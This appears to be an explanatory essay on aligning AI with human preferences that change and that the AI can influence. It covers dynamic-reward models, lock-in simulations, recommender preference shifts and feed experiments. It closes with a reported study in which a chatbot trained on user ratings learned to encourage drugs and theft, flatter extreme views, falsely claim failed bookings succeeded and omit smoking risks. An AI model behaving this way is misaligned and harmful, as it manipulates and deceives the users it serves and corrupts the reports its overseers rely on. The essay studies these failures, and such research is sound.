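# Aligning AI with human preferences that change and that the AI can influence

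## The problem: serving preferences that the AI can change

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people they serve would want. The person whose interests a system should serve is its principal, such as a patient who confides in a health chatbot or a commuter scrolling through a video app. Most methods start from the principal's preferences, meaning which options that person would choose over others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the idea behind these methods preference matching. On this view, an AI is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.

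People's preferences change, and an AI that deals with someone every day can help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and her current preferences. The problem is worse if the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries leaves her more satisfied than pestering her about her diet. It may then help change her preferences to ones it can satisfy more easily, leaving her sincerely content but eating badly.

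### What a fixed reward function assumes

To train a system on preferences, developers first turn them into numbers. A reward function gives each thing the AI does a number that represents how good a person judges it to be. For chatbots, developers usually get this function through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as arguably the most common approach to alignment. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to fit a reward model, which is a program that predicts how highly a person would rate an output. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

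Fitting the reward model takes some assumption about how choices relate to scores. The common one goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality: the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. For two answers A and B, the chance that a person picks A comes out as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss. As $\beta$ grows, the person almost always picks the answer with the higher reward.

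The formula does not include time or the history of the person choosing. If someone picks A in March and B in June, a single pair of rewards, one for each option, can only account for the change as noise, even if the AI spent April and May persuading them to prefer B.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see uses for fixed reward functions. For groceries, travel plans or maths homework, people know roughly how to trade one consideration against another, and the task ends before their values change much. Raters in RLHF also mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, much as one might judge whether a knife is sharp, rather than report what they want for themselves. The problem arises when an assistant helps one person across many parts of life for months or years.

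### How preferences change, and what better information can repair

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name five ways preferences change: adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and choice. Adaptation, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have written about, means coming to want what is within reach, as when people with no prospect of schooling stop wanting it. Drift has no particular cause. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" from left to right that some people make as they age. Learning includes learning about oneself, for instance that one hates camping. Reflection means thinking again about what matters. Choice means changing one's values on purpose. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything, would like to value it slightly less, and wonders whether to spend more time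 with a friend who strikes the right balance.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) brings together much of the evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to a smaller one once it is close. After making a choice, they tend to value what they picked more and what they turned down less, mostly when they had no firm preference to begin with. They also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. Some of these changes are minor, such as a craving that passes within an hour, and don't amount to a change in values. But this effect of wording is a problem for any AI that learns preferences by asking, because the question helps to produce the preference that the AI records. AI systems can also change people's views directly.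 In one experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

One repair is to keep matching preferences, but to match informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more. If a traveller asks for the coast road without knowing that it is closed, an assistant that suggests another road serves them better than one that simply obeys, because the traveller wants to arrive. This handles preference changes that come from learning. It might also handle those that come from reflection, if the AI can model a person as a thinker with limited time and work out what they would want after thinking longer. That is a big assumption, because the same person may reach different conclusions when they think about the same question on two different occasions.

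The repair fails for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's examples, has two job offers, one from the police and one as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than directing her own work, so police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to adjust to their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and then the job will suit her. The later Aneri would know more about policing, but she would be no better informed about how much conformity is worth. Adaptation can be harder still to handle, because an oppressive or addictive environment may have produced the later preferences, which is a reason to trust them less.

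Pettigrew considers whether people's underlying preferences always stay the same, and discusses a case where they don't seem to. A person values evenings with friends and volunteering over family life, adopts a child, and then values raising the child more. Pettigrew finds no underlying preference in this case that stays the same throughout. By contrast, someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a vintage steam train at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along, with only their body changing. Informed preferences would be enough if every case were like that. Asking which preferences the person would prefer to have doesn't help much, since those higher-order preferences often change too, and a new parent is usually glad to have a parent's preferences.

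### Serving the present self, or all of them

If better information cannot settle the matter, the AI could serve whatever preferences the person has at the moment. This seems to respect the person's autonomy, but the AI partly shapes the preferences they will have later. A system rewarded whenever the person is satisfied can get more reward by making the person easier to satisfy, and training can produce that strategy without anybody intending manipulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this in a 2019 book. Micah Carroll, who studied under Russell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, examined the problem first in recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees next, and then more generally in the 2024 paper that opened with Alice.

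Holding the AI to the preferences it learned at the start brings the opposite danger, lock-in, where the AI keeps a person's preferences as they were when it learned them, even if the person would otherwise have changed. Tomašev and colleagues built a simple model of how this could happen. A user's values are a point $V$ in a space of possible values, and the AI's picture of them is a second point $M$, a running average of the user's values over time. At each step the AI moves the user by $\alpha(M - V)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of its influence. Since $M$ lags behind $V$, the AI pulls the user towards their past values. In the simulations, a strong fixed pull hinders people from adjusting when their social environment changes. The pull is an assumption of the model, so the simulations show what would happen if assistants worked this way but don't measure how strongly real assistants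 pull people towards their past values.

Another possibility is to give every self a say. Philosophers such as Brian Hedden speak of the time-slices that make up a person, so that Aneri now and Aneri in five years each count as one. Pettigrew's proposal is that the self who has to decide should use a weighted average over past, present and future selves:

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\, U_i(o)$$

Here $U_i(o)$ is how much self $i$ values outcome $o$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. In a made-up example, Aneri's present self values the conservation job at 7 and the police job at 3, and the self she would become in the police values the police job at 7.5. Her values would not change in the conservation job, so it scores 7 whatever the weights. The police job scores $3w + 7.5(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight of her present self. This exceeds 7 only if $w$ is below one-ninth.

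The result therefore depends on the weights, and there is no agreed way to justify them. Pettigrew devotes the second part of the book to this problem. In one example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has since lost all interest. She must now choose between joining her friends' band and studying physics at university. It is unclear whether her past ambition should count, or whether a self ten years from now should count for less than next year's. Weighting also assumes that a score of 7 from one self means the same as a 7 from another, which is contentious. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who resets the weights at each decision, even sensibly, can end up with plans that contradict one another.

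A further problem arises with an AI because it partly shapes a person's future selves, so it can raise the average by bringing about a self who is easy to please. Pettigrew discusses a related problem in work on nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that steer people towards one of them. A person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

Other philosophers object to dividing the person up at all. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, responds to Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity over time involves no deep further fact. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument but replies that the unity of a person is practical. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own signals to the limbs, the person couldn't act, so the halves would have to settle on one action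 for the body they share. Much the same holds over time, because careers, friendships and most other things that matter to people take years, and whoever pursues them already identifies with the person who will carry on. As Korsgaard puts it, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that Kantian answers to Parfit of this kind fail.

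Pettigrew's and Korsgaard's positions may be closer than they look. Pettigrew thinks a person should decide as a "corporate entity" made up of many selves. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, whose citizens become a single agent by adopting a way to resolve their conflicts, and a set of weights could be one such way. But on Korsgaard's account the person has to adopt the weights, so an engineer choosing them on the person's behalf would not count.

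Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take these difficulties as a reason to align assistants with the standards of their role instead of with preferences. Carroll and colleagues stay with preferences for the time being and try to state exactly what goes wrong. (Carroll is an author of both papers, so their agreement on the diagnosis is not independent confirmation.)

### A model in which the person can change

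The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. It has the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a single reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over $H$ steps.

A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) puts the person into the model as well. It has five parts:

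- $S$, the states of the world outside the person.
- $A$, the actions open to the AI, which may include doing nothing.
- $\Theta$, the cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ is everything in a person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and mood.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, one reward function for each cognitive state. It gives the score that the person, when in state $\theta$, assigns to the AI taking action $a$ in world state $s$ with the result $s'$.
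- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, a transition rule giving the probability of the next world state together with the next cognitive state.

At each step, the AI acts, and both the world and the person may change. What the person is like next depends on the AI's action and on what they are like now.

In a DR-MDP, the reward function a person has in one cognitive state also evaluates what happens when they are in another. For example, most sober people have a view on whether a friend should hand them the car keys after six drinks, and they may hold a different view once they are drunk. A DR-MDP therefore gives each step one score per cognitive state, rather than the single score of an ordinary MDP, and nothing in the definition determines which score to use.

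Carroll and colleagues argue that treating a person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, only hides the choice of which state's preferences to use. A person may begin a step in one cognitive state and end it in another, and may judge the step good in one and bad in the other. The natural reading is to score the step by the first state's preferences, but that already assumes that each moment should be judged by the person as they are at that moment. It also leaves out what people now think of things that might happen to them after they have changed.

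The DR-MDP's definition of a cognitive state is deliberately loose. In practice, $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available technique would learn from the person in state $\theta$, including the effects of hunger, false beliefs and mistakes. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the DR-MDP, track beliefs separately from preferences and criticize the earlier model for ignoring the different layers of what people value, from passing urges to lasting commitments. Separating beliefs from preferences seems right in principle, since correcting someone's false belief is different from giving them a new taste. Carroll and colleagues agree that the separation would be worth having, but they doubt that current techniques can achieve it. They are equally doubtful that anyone can recover a single "true" underlying reward function, which would require either a complete model of human bias or a person in an ideal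 frame of mind.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. The outside world stays the same, so Bob's two reward functions depend only on what the system does.

| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
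|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | +10 | −100 |
| Bob once changed | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies to every step, including those at which Bob is in the other state. Bob as he is would want the system to leave him alone even if he had become a believer, and the changed Bob would want the exposure even if he had lapsed. Over ten steps, a policy of never showing the material scores +100 by the first row and −1,000 by the second. Always showing it scores −1,000 by the first and +1,000 by the second. Mixing the two policies does not resolve the conflict, because each exposure lowers the first row's total by 110 points compared with inaction, and each inaction lowers the second row's total by 200 compared with exposure.

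Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous because no single policy is best according to all the reward functions the person might come to have. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ over the $H$ steps when the person in state $\theta$ judges all of them. The case is ambiguous if no single $\pi$ maximizes $J_\theta$ for every $\theta$ that some policy could bring about. A change in the person is not enough to make a case ambiguous. If the changed Bob also preferred that the system leave him alone, inaction would be best by both rows.

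The example depends on its numbers, which were chosen as plausible reports from a person in each state. If Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, his score should arguably be far below −100, low enough to outweigh years of later enthusiasm. But then the changed Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

A second example shows that people can judge two cases differently even when the rewards are the same. Diana is tired and on the couch with her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she gives inaction +10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she gives inaction −100 and a nudge +100. The rewards and transitions match Bob's, and only the labels differ. Yet many people who side with Bob as he is would side with Diana once she has changed, though Carroll and colleagues allow that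 nudging her may be paternalistic. Anyone with both intuitions needs something beyond the structure of the DR-MDP to tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues concede that adding more of the morally relevant facts to each description might be enough. That is easy for one toy example, but the designers of a social media feed would have to do it for every nudge towards a hobby, holiday or political party.

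## Choosing which of a person's evaluations to optimise

The DR-MDP does not specify which of a person's selves should score each step. Developers make this choice even if they never consider it, because their feedback comes from a person at a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues identify that moment for several common training methods, then compare eight ways of making this choice.

### Which self current systems serve

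Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning usually count engagement, such as clicks, as the reward. A click reflects the user's preferences when the post appears, so adding up clicks amounts to real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's evaluation at that step. A system can also raise this total by moving the user into a state in which they click more, even though it seems reasonable to have each moment judged by the person living through it.

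Bob starts with his original outlook, under which he scores inaction at +10 and exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once exposure has made him a believer, he scores further exposure at +100. Over two steps, inaction earns 20 and exposure earns 0 (−100, then +100), so the best policy leaves him alone. Over three steps, inaction earns 30 and exposure earns 100, so the best policy exposes him. Each further step adds 90 to exposure's lead.

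RLHF looks more like final reward, where the person as they are at the end scores every step. Raters compare finished answers, so they judge with opinions the answers may already have changed. Over three steps, Bob's final self gives inaction 30 and exposure 300. Even with one step, exposure is the better policy, by 100 to 10, because the scores of the Bob who objected don't count. In a chatbot, the same incentive would favour winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

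A developer might instead learn someone's reward function once and then train the system against it over long interactions. This resembles initial reward, which scores everything as the person would at the start. Bob's initial self gives inaction 30 and exposure −300. This looks like the best of the three, but only because Bob starts with the outlook that most readers share.

These matches are loose. RLHF resembles final reward if each word fragment that the chatbot produces counts as a step. If each reply counts as a step, RLHF usually optimises only the next reply, which is a different objective. Raters are also often not the people who will use the chatbot, so its direct incentive is to sway the raters. When the data mix feedback from many people in different moods, the learned reward may not match any one person's evaluations at any one time. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such an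 accidental mixture would strike a better balance than the clean cases. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

### Two defences of the usual approach

The defence discussed earlier, a single reward function that takes the person's cognitive state as an input, is most naturally read as real-time reward, so optimising it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any of these objectives if the state includes the whole history of the interaction and the total reward is given at the end. So a fixed reward function always exists for the chosen objective, but it doesn't help anyone choose the objective.

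A bolder defence is that real-time reward gives the right result in Bob's case. If the changed Bob really gains 100 from each exposure, perhaps the system should change him, and the example only looks bad to people who already think his first outlook counts for more. This defence has some force, because the example relies on the reader finding the outcome objectionable. Carroll and colleagues reply that it needs two contested assumptions: that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that +100 from one Bob means as much as +100 from the other. They largely accept the first, since their objectives use sums, but stay neutral on the second.

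They have a better example for this purpose, because it doesn't require taking sides between selves. Suppose a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before being influenced, and 25 and 20 afterwards. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points at every step. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The best policy under real-time reward therefore overrides a preference that both selves share.

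Someone who reads the scores as amounts of happiness can still defend this, since the person ends up happier. But that defence supports maximising happiness regardless of what people prefer, and preference matching was supposed to be based on their preferences.

### The eight objectives

Several of the other objectives use the inaction policy, in which the AI does nothing, as a baseline for how the person would have changed without the AI. The last column gives Bob's totals over three steps, first for constant inaction and then for constant exposure.

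| Objective | Whose scores count | Motive | Failure | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each step, the person as they are then | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please | 30 / 100 |
| Final | At every step, the person as they end up | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection | 30 / 300 |
| Initial | At every step, the person as they started | Changing the person seems to gain nothing | Lock-in, and sometimes influence anyway | 30 / −300 |
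| Natural shifts | At each step, the person as they would be by then under the inaction policy | Leaves room for ordinary change | Cannot aim to improve on ordinary change, and can still reward influence | 30 / −300 |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the person must change exactly as under the inaction policy | Rules influence out | Often permits little beyond inaction | 30 / not allowed |
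| Myopic | The next step only, judged by the present person | Later changes bring no gain | Quick influence can still pay, and the system is less capable | 10 / −100 (one step) |
| Privileged | At every step, one state that somebody has picked as correct | If one view is right, use it | Somebody has to pick it | 30 / −300 or −300 / 300 |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must score the policy at least as high as inaction | No self loses by the AI's existence | Often only inaction passes | 30 / not allowed |

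Natural shifts reward resembles an objective that Carroll had earlier tried on simulated users of a recommender system. The two figures for privileged reward depend on which version of Bob we treat as correct.

Several objectives look safer in Bob's column than they are. If he starts out believing conspiracy theories, a system that optimises either initial or myopic reward will keep giving him more of them.

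### Serving the initial self

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every best policy under it changes the person differently from the inaction policy. Initial reward can create this incentive even though the person's later preferences never enter the score, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he hates it.

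The best policy by the initial Derek's scores is to push him into poetry and then keep encouraging him forever. Once he has become a poet, he scores each step of that encouragement at −10. A friend who had urged him on would presumably let him quit, but this objective ignores his wish to quit. Natural shifts reward gives the same result because it uses the scores Derek would have had without the assistant, and without it he would have kept his ambition.

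The objective doesn't reward Derek's change of heart itself. The change is a side effect of the life that his earlier self wanted. Some earlier research on AI incentives counted only cases in which the system gains from the change itself. Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects too, which seems right, since Derek is just as miserable even if nobody intended it.

More often, optimising initial reward leads to lock-in. Suppose the system learns Bob's reward function when he already believes in conspiracy theories, and he later drifts back to his original outlook by chance. The best policy under that reward function is to show him more conspiracy theories until he believes again. Similarly, if Charlie's therapy chatbot learned what he wanted while he still endorsed some unhealthy habits of thought, it would encourage those habits even if he had been about to question them. Retraining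 the system periodically may not help, because a person whom it has kept in one state will report the same preferences again.

Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together and the person comes to like whichever job they do. Suppose the person starts out caring only about the score and about carrying plates. Under initial reward, the robot does best by keeping them away from the onions, even when adding one to a pot would raise the score, because they might come to like handling onions. Under real-time reward, the robot does best by blocking the plates until the person gives up and starts handling onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate, which gives someone who likes handling onions more to enjoy.

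### Lock-in across a society

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a simulation that applies their model of lock-in to 1,000 people, each with an assistant. It runs for 10,000 steps by default. Each person's values are 60 numbers, 40 for society at large and 20 for their own community. Four things change these values at each step: a little random exploration, the average of the neighbours' values, the assistant's pull towards the person's past values, and a pull towards the values that work best in the person's surroundings. These best values drift, and in some runs they also jump. People do better the closer their values are to the best ones.

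Assistants that pulled more strongly left people worse off, even when their surroundings only drifted. After one extreme jump in the surroundings, people with weakly pulling assistants (α = 0.1) were far out of step with them at first but soon caught up, while people with strongly pulling assistants (α = 0.5) stayed out of step. The second group also kept using their assistants heavily, because in the model people stop using an assistant only when it disagrees with them, and these assistants were as out of date as their users.

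For a single person in steadily drifting surroundings, the equations give the number of steps by which the person's values trail behind:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $w$ is how strongly the person learns from their surroundings and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its model of them. With the simulation's default values ($w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$), the lag is 20 steps without any pull, 40 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 120 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

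Most of this result comes from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the pull exists and that people gain only by keeping up with society, so under steady drift even the slightest pull does harm. It also treats whatever direction society moves in as the right one. If a society were giving up on human rights, anyone who still believed in them would count as badly adapted under the same equations. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that attachment to past values might protect people in such a case.

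The ratio $\alpha/\lambda$ is more informative, because an assistant with a strong pull can do little harm if it updates quickly. Fast updating helps in the simulation because the surroundings keep drawing people towards new values, which gives the assistant a change to follow. Bob feels no such draw while the exposure continues, so retraining may not cure his lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest weakening the pull whenever someone falls behind. Doing that exactly would require knowing which values currently work best, and outside a simulation an assistant would have to rely on a rough substitute.

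### How far ahead the system looks

The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts in training. Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon prevents unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects, any of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to wear down somebody's resistance, a system that trains on five at a time cannot learn to do it.

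It also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. Compared with inaction, changing Bob loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so exposure has the higher total from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this to finite, deterministic models with two cognitive states, where the person leaves the starting state only if the AI takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and can never return. Suppose that, once the person has changed, some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy that never changes them, by some fixed margin. Then at every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies under real-time reward change the person. This is because the loss from bringing about the change is one-off, while the margin adds up with every step.

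The theorem's conditions are strict enough to exclude even Bob, who returns to his original outlook when the exposure stops. Real people also recover, and chance affects how they change. So the theorem shows that long horizons can create this pressure, but it doesn't predict when the pressure will affect a deployed system's behaviour.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon leaves out the later harms of influence. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click from a trusting user, who then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations and engages less. A system that counts only the next step shows the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon shows ordinary news until near the end of that horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn how to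 make its users addicted, which takes longer than a single click. There is no general rule for whether a longer horizon reduces influence. Carroll and colleagues even construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one.

Developers also may not know what horizon their system has. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the viewer's whole session to last. Session length depends on later recommendations too, even though the system looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that long-horizon training would have found. They concede that real predictions are rough and that users change in the meantime, so it is an open question how closely actual recommenders approach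 that policy.

### Is there a true reward function?

Developers may be optimising the wrong evaluations, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can recover a single true reward function beneath a person's moods, mistakes and phases. If each person had such a function, developers could optimise it and ignore the person's other evaluations.

Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires telling preferences from mistakes. A program that assumes chess players are competent would treat a beginner's blunders as attempts to lose. Theoretical work has shown that no general method can learn people's biases from their behaviour. Another option is to use the evaluations a person would make in an ideal frame of mind. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an observer who could judge perfectly, but this observer would have to know everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on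 AI risk, proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can get into that state to be asked.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fixed tastes and changing circumstances explain behaviour better than changing tastes do. If they are right, there may be stable tastes to find, but developers would still have only the scores that people give, and those differ from one year to the next.

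Better measurement wouldn't settle which evaluations to optimise. Carroll and colleagues' analysis assumes that the AI knows exactly what every self would say about every step, and the selves still conflict. A true reward function that covered them all would have to include the correct way to resolve the conflict, so anyone who assumes that such a function exists is also assuming that there is a correct way.

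### Allowing only what every self accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids picking a self. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$J_\theta(\pi) \geq J_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every possible self } \theta$$

where $J_\theta$ is, as before, the expected total when the person in state $\theta$ judges every step. Among the policies that pass, the AI must follow one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. The test compares each self's scores only with that same self's scores, so it never assumes that a 7 from one means the same as a 7 from another.

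This rule can permit a lot of influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could talk them into either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may push Taylor towards either career.

Bob's selves do not agree in this way. Any exposure lowers the total by the unchanged Bob's scores, so every policy that exposes him fails. That leaves only doing nothing, which the changed Bob would score at −300 over three steps. The same rule would stop Diana's personal trainer from nudging her at all, since the tired Diana objects to every nudge.

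ParetoUD also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a recommender because it has to recommend something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option because a system ranking posts by users' votes would show it by default, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Each of the other seven objectives can leave some self worse off than if the system had never existed, which ParetoUD's caution prevents. Where only inaction meets ParetoUD's requirement, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether to build the system at all.

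Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that all eight objectives share a gap. Bob can score what the system shows him, but he has no direct way to score being changed into a different person. Kanwal and Tran would regulate that change rather than choose which version of the person to satisfy. They ask whether a person's values develop coherently, on good information and without manipulation, and whether the person endorses the result on reflection. Their approach still requires someone to decide what counts as manipulation.

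## Measuring how a system shifts its users

Whichever evaluations developers choose to optimise, they need to know how much their system changes its users. They can't learn this from engagement figures, because someone whose tastes the system has replaced may click just as much as before.

### Predicting shifts before release

In the early 2020s, simulations by David Krueger and colleagues and by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggested that a recommender could raise engagement by changing its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict such changes before deployment, using records of how people used earlier recommenders.

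The records contain only the items each user saw and the ones they clicked, so the method has to infer preferences from clicks. It represents each item as a list of numbers $x$ and the user's preferences at step $t$ as another list $u_t$. The item's value to the user is $x \cdot u_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into the chance of each click. A neural network predicts a user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can check these predictions directly, so training adjusts the network until the clicks they imply match the recorded clicks.

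Developers can then use the network to test a recommender before any user has used it. The network predicts a user's preferences, the new recommender offers some items, the click formula picks one, and the simulated click is added to the user's history for the next step. Repeating this for many users shows how the new recommender would tend to shift their preferences.

It is harder to tell a harmful shift from an ordinary one. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining harm. They pick two kinds of change that they trust not to be especially bad, which they call "safe shifts", and flag whatever departs from them. Under one, preferences stay as they were at the start. Under the other, preferences change as they would if the recommender showed items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The size of a departure is

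$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks under the new recommender, $u_t$ is what they prefer by then, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have preferred under the safe shift. A large $D$ means that the user likes what they are getting mainly because the recommender has changed them.

Developers can penalise departures by training the recommender on the sum of three scores: each item's value to the user as they are at that step, as they were at the start, and as they would be under the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally and tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 records of ten steps each. The simulated users drifted towards tastes that were easy to satisfy, and some tastes made their clicks more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those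 tastes. The table compares recommenders that consider only the next step with ones that use reinforcement learning to plan over many steps.

| | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
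| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalised version had a sum of 16.05, compared with 6.33 without the penalty, but this mostly shows that the training worked, since it optimised that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, which few companies would accept lightly. The simulated users' preferences stayed closer to the two safe paths with the penalty, which is slightly less circular evidence that it helped.

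The recommenders behind these figures were trained directly on the simulated users. A real developer would probably have to train and test on the network's imitation of users instead, and Carroll and colleagues tried that too. The unpenalised recommender then had a true sum of 3.36, but the network's estimate was 7.17. The penalised one had a true sum of 15.52, close to the estimate of 15.15. The network therefore ranked the two correctly but gave the worse one more than twice its true score. Such estimates are good enough for choosing between two candidates, but a developer who checked a single system against a pass mark could easily approve it by mistake.

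The bigger limitation is that the users were simulated, in a setting Carroll and colleagues chose so that reinforcement learning would manipulate them. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which might take far more data to model. And real users' "initial" preferences would be the ones they have when the new recommender takes over, possibly after years of using older recommenders.

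### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments have the same problem with the starting point. In earlier studies on Meta's platforms, researchers switched off the feed algorithm for some users and found no effect on their political attitudes, but the algorithm might have shaped those attitudes before the experiment began.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Some had already been using the algorithmic feed and others had not, so the experiment tested the effects of switching it on and of switching it off. The researchers found that switching it on increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. For example, these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that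 Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Switching it off did not produce a matching shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them once it was off. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off could therefore have missed a change that the algorithm had caused.

Outside researchers can also run such tests without a platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Some saw more posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy, and others saw fewer. Feelings towards the other party cooled in the first group and warmed in the second, by about two points on a 100-point scale,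 according to Northeastern University. The effect was small, but the experiment was short and changed only the order of posts.

### What chatbots learn from users' ratings

Chatbot developers can look for a related problem during training, when users' ratings serve as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users and gave the ratings in three of the four kinds of task, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

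In two of the four kinds of task, the chatbot got good ratings by going along with what users already wanted. Some users treated it as a therapist and hoped it would encourage them to take drugs or steal, and it learned to do so. Others asked political questions, and it learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

In the other two, the chatbot learned to change what users did or believed. When a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks, and many more of them went ahead. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

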